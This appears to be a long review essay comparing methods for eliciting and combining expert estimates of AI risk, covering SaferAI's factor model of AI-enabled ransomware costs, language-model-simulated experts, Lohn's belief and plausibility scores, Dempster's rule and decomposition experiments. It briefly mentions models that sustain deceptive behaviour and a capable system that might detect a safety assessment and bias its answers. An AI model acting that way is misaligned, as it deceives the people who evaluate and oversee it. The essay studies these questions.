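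The organizers acknowledge that they asked about responsibility only as a whole. Separate ratings for each of its three parts would have shown how much of the disagreement was about facts, how much about values, and how much about what "responsibility" meant. But the survey was already long, and asking for three ratings instead of one for every actor and risk would have made it considerably longer. A shorter option would be to ask for separate ratings only where experts disagree widely in the first round.

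The organizers conclude that the Delphi method exposes these disagreements rather than resolving them, and they suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step. Their evidence that the method exposes disagreements is stronger for the written comments than for the scores. The published medians and averages show which topics divided the panel, but the reasons emerged mostly from the comments.

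## SaferAI's factor-by-factor estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime

In the Delphi study, experts had to fit ten kinds of harm onto one five-level scale, and that scale caused many of their misunderstandings. SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on AI risk management, asked narrower questions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could add to the yearly cost of nine types of cyberattack, counting all harm in dollars. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one type, ransomware attacks on small companies by organized criminal groups. Large language models playing the part of experts made estimates for all nine types.

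*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general procedure. Both papers appeared in December 2025. The researchers describe their figures as a first attempt and advise against using them for decisions.

### Four factors and a fixed level of AI

SaferAI splits the damage from one type of attack into four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

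Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, for an expected damage of $50 million a year. If AI brings in 20% more groups, lets each attempt 50% more attacks, doubles the success rate and raises the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage rises to $198 million, almost four times as much. This calculation assumes the factors don't affect each other, although a higher success rate would probably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left this link out.

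The researchers first used past data to estimate each factor, assuming criminals got no significant help from AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the results. The nine experts then estimated what each number would be with AI. Because they all started from the same baseline, the study mostly records disagreement about the effect of AI and would miss most disagreement about how much ransomware costs today.

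The questions also fixed how capable the AI was. Each one specified a task from Cybench or BountyBench, two public sets of cybersecurity tests, as the hardest the AI could reliably do, and the experts estimated the factor on that assumption. Their estimates therefore didn't depend on how fast they thought AI would improve. But they still had to infer what else the AI could do, so two people answering the same question could imagine different systems.

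For the ransomware scenario, the probability of success was the product of the probabilities of several steps, six of which the experts estimated. To limit the work, the researchers left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. The damage had two parts, the ransom and the cost of recovery. With the number of actors and the number of attempts, that made ten factors, each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates in each round.

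### The IDEA protocol

The experts followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi procedure. In this protocol, experts answer alone, discuss their answers and reasons as a group, and answer alone again. The organizers then combine the second set of answers. SaferAI held the discussion online, with superforecasters as facilitators. In a live discussion, experts can ask what a colleague meant, which the participants in the 24-risk study could not easily do, but they probably lose some of the protection of anonymity.

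Under the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers for every estimate: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. In many surveys, the researchers set the confidence level, for example by asking for a 90% range. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that letting experts choose it reduces overconfidence.

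The bounds can show a disagreement that best guesses hide. Suppose two experts both give 300 as their best guess for the number of criminal groups, but one thinks the number must lie between 200 and 400, and the other between 200 and 1,000. For quantities, SaferAI fits a curve with lower limit a, most likely value m and upper limit b, and its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

The two experts have the same best guess, but the first's mean is 300 and the second's is 400. A survey that asked only for best guesses would not show this difference.

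Readers need the confidence figure to compare one expert's range with another's. One expert might give a range of 10–40% with 90% confidence, and another 20–30% with 50% confidence. The first range is three times as wide, but if both experts' uncertainty follows a bell curve, the standard deviations are 9.1 and 7.4 percentage points, so the first expert is only about a quarter more uncertain.

### Where the nine experts differed

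SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a process that took weeks or months. They can't represent the whole field, but their answers can show which questions well-informed people disagree on.

The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. The variation in quantity estimates also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while the variation in probability estimates stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what a very capable system would mean for crime. They also point out that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no such limit.

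The 100% limit on probabilities may make the experts look closer on them than they are. The baselines for the six steps were between about 30% and 80%, so AI could raise the highest by at most a quarter. But the six baselines multiply to about 3%, which leaves room for a thirtyfold increase in the combined probability. An expert who adds ten percentage points to every step gets about 9%, nearly three times the baseline. As with Carlsmith's premises, small differences between experts on each step can produce a large difference in the combined probability.

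The workshop discussion shows why the experts gave different numbers. The table gives some of their arguments.

| Estimate | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Newcomers could operate without established partners | Newcomers mainly lack reputation and criminal contacts, not skill |
| Attempts per group | AI could do the most time-consuming work | Groups may avoid extra attacks that attract attention |
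| Chance that the victim pays | AI could make demands more persuasive | Company policy often decides, and victims may have professional help |
| Size of the ransom | AI could find new ways to put pressure on victims | Groups already ask for what they think a company can afford |
| Cost of recovery | More thorough attacks are harder to repair | Attacks on small companies already reach most of what matters |

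Most of these are disagreements about what limits ransomware today. Two experts can have the same view of an AI system and still disagree about its effect if one thinks criminals are short of skill and the other thinks they are short of trusted partners. Causal claims like these were also the largest source of disagreement in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed.

Whether victims would pay was one of the steps experts disagreed about most. Many found it hard to infer from a technical test how well an AI would negotiate. Some argued that earlier systems that were good at programming also tended to be good at negotiating, but that newer training methods had weakened this link. The exercise therefore traced a difference in estimates to a factual question, which researchers could investigate by testing the same systems on both skills.

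One expert gave the same answer for a factor at all five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues list this as an oddity, along with an estimate that was only a third of the baseline and seems to have been made without considering it. The identical answers could be due to carelessness, but they would also make sense if the expert believed that whether a victim pays depends only on company policy, not on how capable the AI is. The expert's written reasons would show which explanation is right.

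The experts also differed in how consistently they gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's mean. The researchers measured this for each expert with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the largest distances and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when their estimates were far from the group's mean as when they were close to it.

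A low score does not necessarily mean that an expert was overconfident, since they may disagree with the group because they have better information. The researchers acknowledge that the whole group could be wrong. They also measured uncertainty by the width of the range without adjusting for stated confidence, so the scores could be misleading for any expert whose confidence changed from question to question.

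SaferAI's account of the human study does not compare the first round with the second, so it gives no evidence on whether discussion brought the experts closer together. SaferAI also didn't ask the experts to estimate the overall damage before scoring the factors, so the study can't show whether scoring the factors separately narrowed their disagreement.

### Why a mixture keeps the disagreement

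To combine the answers, SaferAI first turns each expert's four numbers for each factor into a probability distribution. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get the yearly damage. Repeating this many times produces a mixture distribution, a pool of simulated outcomes to which each expert contributes equally.

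This method keeps each expert's answers together, unlike Froolow's. If one expert gives high numbers for both actors and attempts, the mixture includes the very high totals that person expects.

Suppose Expert E expects damage of $10 million with a standard deviation of $2 million, and Expert F expects $100 million with a standard deviation of $20 million. Averaging their means and standard deviations gives a mean of $55 million and a standard deviation of $11 million. If the experts' distributions and the averaged one are all bell curves, the averaged one implies an 83% chance that the damage will be between $40 million and $70 million, although E considers that practically impossible and F gives it less than a 7% chance. Under the mixture, the chance is about 3%. The mixture has one peak near $10 million and another near $100 million, so a plot of it shows that the experts disagree.

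The variance of a mixture has two parts:

variance of the mixture = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

For E and F, the total variance is 202 + 2,025 = 2,227, in millions of dollars squared. About 91% of it comes from disagreement and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. With more experts or wider ranges, the peaks can merge into one broad curve, which could come from experts who disagree sharply or from experts who agree that the value is very uncertain. Publishing the two parts of the variance separately would let readers distinguish these cases.

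A mixture also has the same mean as a plain average, here $55 million, so a headline that gives only the mean still hides the experts' disagreement. In SaferAI's results for the human experts, the mean damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. This could happen either because a few experts gave very high estimates or because many experts each saw a small chance of enormous damage.

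To find which factors contributed most to uncertainty about total damage, Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total damage changes once one factor is known. No factor alone explained the uncertainty, and they conclude that all four contribute about equally. For eight of the nine scenarios, however, the estimates came only from language models, which varied less among themselves than the humans did. The measure also combines individual uncertainty with disagreement, so the result does not show that the four factors divided the human experts equally.

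Drawing each factor separately can also make very high and very low totals too rare. If an expert is unsure whether AI will help criminals at all, that expert's high values for different factors belong together, as do the low ones, but independent draws mix them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be related, and that most current models treat the factors as independent. Asking experts about all 45 pairs would make a long survey much longer, and their answers would add more uncertainty.

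### Experts simulated by language models

SaferAI used simulated experts because human experts are scarce and slow to consult. The researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and asked it to estimate each factor as each specialist would. They used only one round of estimates because, in initial trials, combining the first estimates and asking again did not noticeably improve the answers.

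In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. If the simulated estimates for actors, attempts and damage were each half the human ones, the total would be an eighth as large, because the three are multiplied. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts were also less uncertain, especially about very capable AI.

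The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks. Both groups knew the baselines, and on a step that already succeeds 80% of the time, anyone who expects AI to help must answer between 80% and 100%. Even people who knew nothing about cybercrime would give similar answers. A better test would compare the simulated experts with a simple rule, such as always adding five points to the baseline. The simulated experts matched the humans much less closely on quantities, which were a harder test because they have no upper limit.

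Agreement among the five simulated experts is weaker evidence still, because one model generated all their answers. Matching answers may therefore be closer to one opinion repeated five times than to a consensus of five people. Murray and colleagues also suspect that the five descriptions may have been too similar.

In other checks by Murray and colleagues, the simulated estimates rose when the AI or the attackers became more capable, and stayed similar when the researchers switched between the two benchmarks. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts in an earlier study. The first two results show that the estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates can still be badly wrong. The third is hard to interpret because the two human groups disagreed, so matching one meant differing from the other.

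Narrow ranges can also distort the results. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that the best AI systems of October 2025 would reduce the damage. This was partly because the models predicted that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, and partly because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. For example, the expert whose limits were 200 and 1,000 groups had a best guess of 300 and a mean of 400. If a simulated expert then gives a best guess of 320 with AI, but limits of 250 and 390, the expected number of groups falls by a fifth, to 320, even though the best guess has risen.

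Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants doubted simulated experts, but that there was also a strong desire to test them. They also warn of circularity, because the systems making the estimates resemble the systems whose risks are being estimated. A more capable system might recognize that it is in a safety assessment and give biased answers. Comparing the simulated experts' estimates with measured results, where those exist, would be more informative than comparing them with people's estimates again.

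The simulated experts may be more useful for finding arguments than for weighing them. When estimating the number of criminal groups, they disagreed mainly about whether newcomers lack technical skill or lack organization and resources, which is much the same issue that divided the human experts. An organizer could use a model to list likely disputes before the human experts meet, which would save time even if the model's estimates were wrong.

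### Do published numbers show experts where they disagree?

Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". A small experiment in the methodology paper supports this. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities to review, having falsified three of them along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. A reviewer given only a total, or a phrase such as "a moderate chance of success", would have had much less to object to. But this was one reviewer checking for errors, which is easier than finding the source of a disagreement between two well-informed people.

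The nine experts' discussion also supports this, because it traced differences in particular numbers to particular beliefs about criminals and victims. The experts could see from the numbers where they disagreed, and they learned why by talking. An outsider who disagrees with the published total can check which factor is responsible, but can't tell from a group distribution which expert gave a high number or why.

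A single factor can combine several questions. On some steps, the experts disagreed about whether AI would help the weaker groups in this category more than the stronger ones, but each expert gave only an average for all the groups. An expert who thought AI would help weak groups a lot and strong groups not at all could give the same number as one who thought it would help every group a little. The published numbers would not show that these two experts disagreed about which groups to watch.

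Splitting the factors further would separate some of these questions, but Murray and colleagues warn that when experts estimate a narrow step, each may imagine a different way for it to happen, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent attack. An expert who estimates a broader step can allow for many possibilities without naming them all. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at the workshop also worried that more detail would give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

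An organizer could test this claim directly by giving one group of outside experts only the total and another group the separate factors, then asking both groups to identify their most important disagreement with the estimate. If the second group identified more specific disagreements, and the original experts agreed that these were the right ones, publishing the factors would have done what SaferAI hopes.

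### Comparing different models of the same risk

Everyone in SaferAI's study used the same four factors, so experts who think about cybercrime differently could not record that. Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement at the workshop that the field needs several models rather than one. Similar results from models built on different assumptions should raise confidence in those results, and comparing models whose results differ can show which assumptions matter most. Two models could also give different estimates of the yearly damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a policymaker needs.

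This works only if the models are reasonably independent. Two teams that use the same baseline data, consult the same few specialists and simulate experts with the same language model could agree because they share mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that teams could reuse standard components. That would make models easier to compare and disagreements easier to find, but it would make agreement less reassuring.

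Probabilistic risk assessment offers a different way to score AI risks. Engineers developed it for industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where they trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted it for general-purpose AI. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card then combines the results. Murray and colleagues describe its suggested formula for likelihood as

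P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little past data to justify a precise probability. Someone who can't say whether a chance is 2% or 4% can still choose a band from 1% to 10%. Using bands keeps assessors from arguing over differences their evidence can't settle, and they can more usefully discuss the recorded assumptions.

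Bands can also hide large disagreements and exaggerate small ones. Estimates of 1.1% and 9% fall in the same band, although one is about eight times the other, while 0.9% and 1.1% fall in different bands. The problem would be worse if assessors chose a band for each of the three probabilities that the formula multiplies. Two people who chose 10–100% every time would appear to agree completely, but if one had 10% in mind for each probability and the other 90%, their results would be 0.1% and 73%. Asking assessors for a best guess within each band would reveal that difference with little extra work.

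## Scoring belief, disbelief and ignorance separately

A wide range or a broad band shows that an expert is unsure, but not whether the outcome depends on chance or the expert knows very little about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published in May 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, senior fellow Andrew Lohn proposes scoring what experts know separately from what they don't. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but also to ask them separately how strong the evidence is for it and against it. He counts whatever the evidence leaves open as ignorance.

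### A die with three hidden sides

Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They don't know which side will land face up because the roll is random, and studying the die won't change that. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. They call the person's ignorance of the hidden sides epistemic uncertainty, which turning the die over would remove.

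Lohn uses the die to separate three questions that sound alike:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star on the next roll? Only one side in six definitely has one, so the answer is 1/6. This is the Belief in a star.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Two sides are definitely blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is the Plausibility of a star.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has a star, so if the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the answer is 1/3.

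Lohn records an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In general,

Belief = C,

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I,

probability = C / (C + N).

Belief and Plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory. Lohn uses the probability formula to link them to the estimates experts usually give.

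Lohn argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophe. For example, researchers have evidence that some models keep up deceptive behavior about 85% of the time, which describes randomness, but they don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

### The same probability from different evidence

In Lohn's main example, the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25, since 0.25 / 1 and 0.001 / 0.004 are equal. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and sees a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997.

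A policymaker should treat these two cases differently. If the risk is a well-understood 25%, more research won't help much, and the policymaker has to decide how much to spend on precautions. If the 25% is a ratio of two tiny scores, a little evidence could change it a great deal. Raising N from 0.003 to 0.009 would lower the probability from 25% to 10% but barely change Plausibility.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that the unknown part resembles the known part. Lohn suggests that some experts who say "25%" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and so are reporting Belief but calling it probability. The formula turns that triplet into a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead give 62.5%, and would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into almost 50%. A triplet therefore doesn't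 determine a probability until someone decides how to treat the ignorance.

### What the two camps might disagree about

The concerned and skeptical camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's study started with median probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001. Several pairs of triplets could produce that gap. The middle row is Lohn's example.

| Source of the disagreement | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp |
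|---|---|---|
| What the evidence shows | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.999, 0] |
| How much evidence there is against catastrophe | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] |
| How to fill in ignorance | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] |

In Lohn's example, the camps have the same Belief in catastrophe. They differ because the skeptics think they have substantial evidence that it won't happen, while the concerned camp thinks almost nothing is known. The useful next step would be for the skeptics to set out that evidence.

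In the last row, the camps agree completely about the evidence. The skeptics assume that what they don't know resembles what they do know, and get 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001. The concerned camp splits its ignorance evenly between belief and disbelief, and gets 0.0005 + 0.25, or about 0.25. Reviewing the evidence again would not settle their dispute, which is about what to assume where evidence is lacking.

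Lohn's formula rules out this last case, because it gives everyone with the same triplet the same probability. But Lohn also advises asking experts for the probability as well as the strength of the evidence on each side, which would reveal it. If an expert's scores imply 0.001 but the expert answers 0.25, the expert must be filling in ignorance differently from the formula.

Nobody asked the two camps these questions, so Lohn infers from their written arguments that the concerned camp would give a higher C and the skeptics a higher N. Lohn also thinks the camps handled ignorance differently, since the concerned camp gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, but says both camps' comments are too vague to turn into numbers.

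### Combining two experts

In an appendix, Lohn explains several ways to combine triplets. The best known is Dempster's rule, which treats the experts as independent sources of evidence. Take one expert from each camp and assume that neither admits any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.999, 0]. The analyst multiplies each of one expert's scores by each of the other's:

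- both for catastrophe: 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025
- both against: 0.75 × 0.999 = 0.74925
- one for and one against: 0.25 × 0.999 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.2505

The experts can't both be right where they contradict each other, so Dempster's rule discards that 0.2505 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.00025 / 0.7495, or about 0.0003. That is about a third of the skeptic's estimate and less than 1/700 of the concerned expert's.

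The result is lower than both estimates because the rule counts any estimate below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. Ten independent experts who each said 25% would produce a combined estimate of about 0.002%. This makes sense if catastrophe and survival seemed equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence. But if everyone started at 0.1%, the expert who ended at 25% must have found strong evidence for catastrophe, while the one who stayed at 0.1% found nothing either way. Bayes' theorem would then combine their answers to 25% instead of 0.03%.

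AI experts also share much of their evidence, so treating them as independent means counting the same arguments several times. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their scores and rescales the results. When the experts assign nothing to ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, and it gives about 1.8%.

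Yager's rule, another option in the appendix, counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. The combined triplet is then [0.00025, 0.74925, 0.2505], with a Plausibility of about 0.25. The ignorance score now reflects the experts' disagreement, though a reader who saw only the combined triplet could mistake that disagreement for shared ignorance.

Dempster's rule gives less influence to experts who admit ignorance. Combining the two triplets from Lohn's equal-Belief example gives a Belief of 0.00075 and a Plausibility of 0.50, almost the same Plausibility as the skeptics had alone, because the concerned camp claimed to know very little. This is reasonable if the skeptics know more, but it also gives experts an incentive to overstate their knowledge.

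Lohn considers another pair of experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the rest of each score is ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is 0.042. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results from different methods are an important shortcoming. The individual triplets are more useful for studying disagreement than any combination of them.

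### Zadeh's example

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose original example was about medical diagnosis. In an AI version, one expert might give 0.9 to extinction and 0.1 to permanent disempowerment, while another gives 0.9 to a safe outcome and 0.1 to permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is the only outcome both experts consider possible. Dempster's rule discards the 99% of the combined weight that conflicts and gives disempowerment a Belief of 1, although both experts thought it unlikely.

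*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on the same numbers. Yager's rule gives 0.01 to the shared outcome and 0.99 to ignorance. A rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gives 0.81 to "extinction or safety", the pair of outcomes that the experts respectively consider most likely. This is a better summary because it shows what the experts disagree about. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* also applies a rule by Philippe Smets, which assigns the 0.99 to none of the listed outcomes, and an analyst could take that as a sign that the list is incomplete.

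Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. According to *DSmT*, Haenni argued that the example is misleading and reworked it so that the diagnoses no longer excluded one another. *DSmT* replies that this changes Zadeh's problem instead of solving it. A stronger defense is that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the experts are independent, completely trustworthy and start with equal probabilities for all three outcomes. Each expert has ruled out the outcome the other considers most likely, so only disempowerment remains.

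An analyst can also discount the experts' scores, multiplying them by a reliability below 1 and assigning the rest to ignorance. If each expert is 90% reliable, the combined Belief in disempowerment falls from 1 to 0.13, and extinction and safety get 0.41 each. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, which promotes a rival rule, argues that discounting does not fix the underlying problem when conflict remains high. It also points out that an analyst who rejects results above some level of conflict has no principled way to choose that level. Discounting removes the absurd result here, but the answer then depends heavily on a reliability that the analyst has to guess.

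A problem related to Zadeh's example can arise even when the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, although his exact example can't. If one expert gives catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, as some AI researchers do, and admits no ignorance, the combined estimate will be zero even if twenty others say 99%.

### Is one probability enough?

Many Bayesians would say that experts don't need triplets. In their view, a probability can express any kind of uncertainty, including ignorance, as long as the expert also says how much new evidence would change it. Someone betting on the next roll of Lohn's die needs only the probability of a star, unless they might get to look at the hidden sides before betting.

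An AI expert could say "25%, but a year of research would probably change my mind". The expert might see a two-thirds chance that their estimate would fall to 5% and a one-third chance that it would rise to 65%, which average to 25%. An expert who already knew everything relevant would expect no change. These statements capture much of the difference between Lohn's two triplets, and later events can partly test them. The Forecasting Research Institute's study already collects similar information through conditional forecasts.

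A probability is also easier to use in a decision. With a Belief of 0.001 in extinction and a Plausibility of 0.997, expected deaths could range from eight million to almost eight billion. A policymaker would need another rule to choose a number in that range. Ranking dangers by Plausibility would put those nobody has studied near the top. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high Plausibility figures could motivate more aggressive policy, but such figures would be a poor reason to act unless policymakers treated every other poorly understood danger the same way.

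Lohn replies that probability distributions often impose a structure the evidence can't justify, such as a bell curve. People also already talk about what they believe and what is plausible. Lohn cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who often criticizes the theory but agrees that its language suits the way people summarize evidence. Sensitivity to new evidence also differs slightly from ignorance. An expert's probability may look stable because the expert expects no useful research in the next year, even if the expert knows very little.

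The Bayesian approach seems better for decisions, but only if experts report how much their probabilities could change. Most surveys ask for a single number. Adding either Lohn's questions or a question about sensitivity would show more about why experts disagree.

### Can experts report ignorance consistently?

Suppose two experts have the same evidence and both give a probability of 25%. One thinks half of the relevant information is missing, and the other thinks 90% is. Lohn's formula gives them the triplets [0.125, 0.375, 0.5] and [0.025, 0.075, 0.9]. Their Beliefs differ by a factor of five, although they may disagree only about what counts as relevant information. In that case, using triplets would create a new disagreement about definitions.

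Lohn suggests several questions, including how plausible extinction is and what fraction of the necessary information the expert has. People may not answer these consistently with one another, and no future event will show whether someone was really 90% ignorant. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reviewed methods from several fields and found that evidence theory suits incomplete knowledge, but that its numbers depend heavily on subjective judgment and there are no common standards for calibrating them. They think this has limited its use in regulated industries. In SaferAI's study of cybercrime, some experts widened their ranges when they were far from the group and others hardly did, which is another reason for doubt.

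Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probability because people have had less practice with them. They might instead be more accurate if judging an expert's reliability is easier than judging whether the expert's claim is true, as it can be with a witness in court. But Lohn mainly aims to help people understand and communicate risk, so it matters more whether the scores help them find out why they disagree.

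No one appears to have run that test with AI experts. Lohn had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk, and all the triplets in the brief are illustrations. Jackson and colleagues, who include Lohn, did not list the method among their research priorities in September 2026, but they did call for ways to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, central estimate or upper bound, which is a similar distinction.

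In a small first trial, an organizer could ask people from both camps for a probability and for the strength of the evidence on each side, then ask about ignorance again a few weeks later in different words. If the answers stayed about the same, the triplets would show which row of the table best describes the dispute. If they changed a lot with the wording, the ignorance scores would be a poor measure of what the experts know.

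## Experiments comparing scored and unscored judgment

None of the AI studies randomly assigned similar experts to either score the parts of a risk or give only an overall figure. Researchers in other fields have made that comparison, mostly with students or online volunteers and on questions with known answers. Other researchers have measured how closely people agree when they all score the same thing under the same rules.

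### Splitting a quantity into factors

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania to estimate up to five quantities, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, which for tobacco were about the population, the share who smoked, how much they smoked and how many cigarettes make up a pound. The researchers then combined those answers.

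Tests on three groups of students gave 13 comparisons between answering a question directly and splitting it into parts. Splitting was significantly more accurate in nine and very slightly less accurate in one. On a question about tobacco, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting helped most where students knew least, but their answers were still poor. When one group estimated how many postcards students had sent to a radio contest, splitting cut the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148.

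MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting a question into parts helps only when the answer is a very large, unfamiliar number. They randomly assigned 280 people to direct or split versions of ten questions. They also published the quartiles of the answers, which show how splitting affected disagreement. In the table, error is the typical factor by which people's answers were too high or too low, and spread is the upper quartile divided by the lower quartile.

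| Quantity | Error, direct | Error, split | Spread, direct | Spread, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 138 |
| Bank failures | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
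| Athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Men's pants made per year | 17 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| World wheat production | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |

Splitting narrowed the spread of estimates for four of the six large quantities but only one of the four small ones. On nine of the ten questions, spread and error either both fell or both rose.

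The exception is car accidents. The middle half of the direct answers ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, but the true number was 24.1 million. These people agreed fairly well on an answer that was far too low. The middle half of the split answers ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a wider range that included the truth. (An error of 1.9 is too small to fit those quartiles, so at least one of the published figures for the split answers must be wrong.)

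In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments, splitting an estimate into parts reduced accuracy most for the question about Argentine immigrants. People disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, and their errors on different parts were related. Even for the US population, which the researchers had expected people to know, the median answer was off by a factor of two. Errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

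Splitting an AI risk into parts should therefore help when experts can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. Some of SaferAI's factors are probably easier to estimate, since experts started from data on past ransomware attacks. Carlsmith's alignment premise probably isn't, since his reviewers' answers ranged from 0.1% to 95%. The experiments also tested estimates of large counts, which people have little intuition for. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that tiny probabilities might pose the same difficulty, but they didn't test any.

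One recommendation is to run a trial with about 20 people before splitting a question into parts. If the recombined answers differ more from each other than the direct answers do, the organizer should ask the question directly. A survey of AI risk experts could easily run such a trial. But this rule favors the format that produces more agreement, and the evidence that agreement goes with accuracy comes from ten questions with known answers.

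### Rating the parts before the verdict

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony argue that people form an overall impression early and then see each part of a decision in a way that fits it. To counter this, they propose the mediating assessments protocol. A group lists a handful of attributes that matter to the decision, and people rate each one using only the evidence about that attribute, without influencing one another. They discuss the decision as a whole only after finishing all the ratings, and they don't give the attributes fixed weights.

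The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted a recruit's later performance better than interviewers' general impressions had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

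Research on hiring supports this. In a 2022 reanalysis, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. In 1995, James Conway and colleagues analyzed 111 estimates of agreement between interviewers from earlier studies and found that interviewers agreed more when they asked standard questions. Rating several traits also increased agreement when a formula combined the ratings, but there was no evidence that it did when interviewers combined them in their heads. This is a problem for the protocol because it leaves that last step to judgment.

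Structured interviews improve hiring partly by providing better information, because the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions. Scoring risk factors doesn't give AI experts new information in this way. Most of them have also held a view about catastrophe for years, so scoring can't keep them from forming an overall impression before they rate the separate factors.

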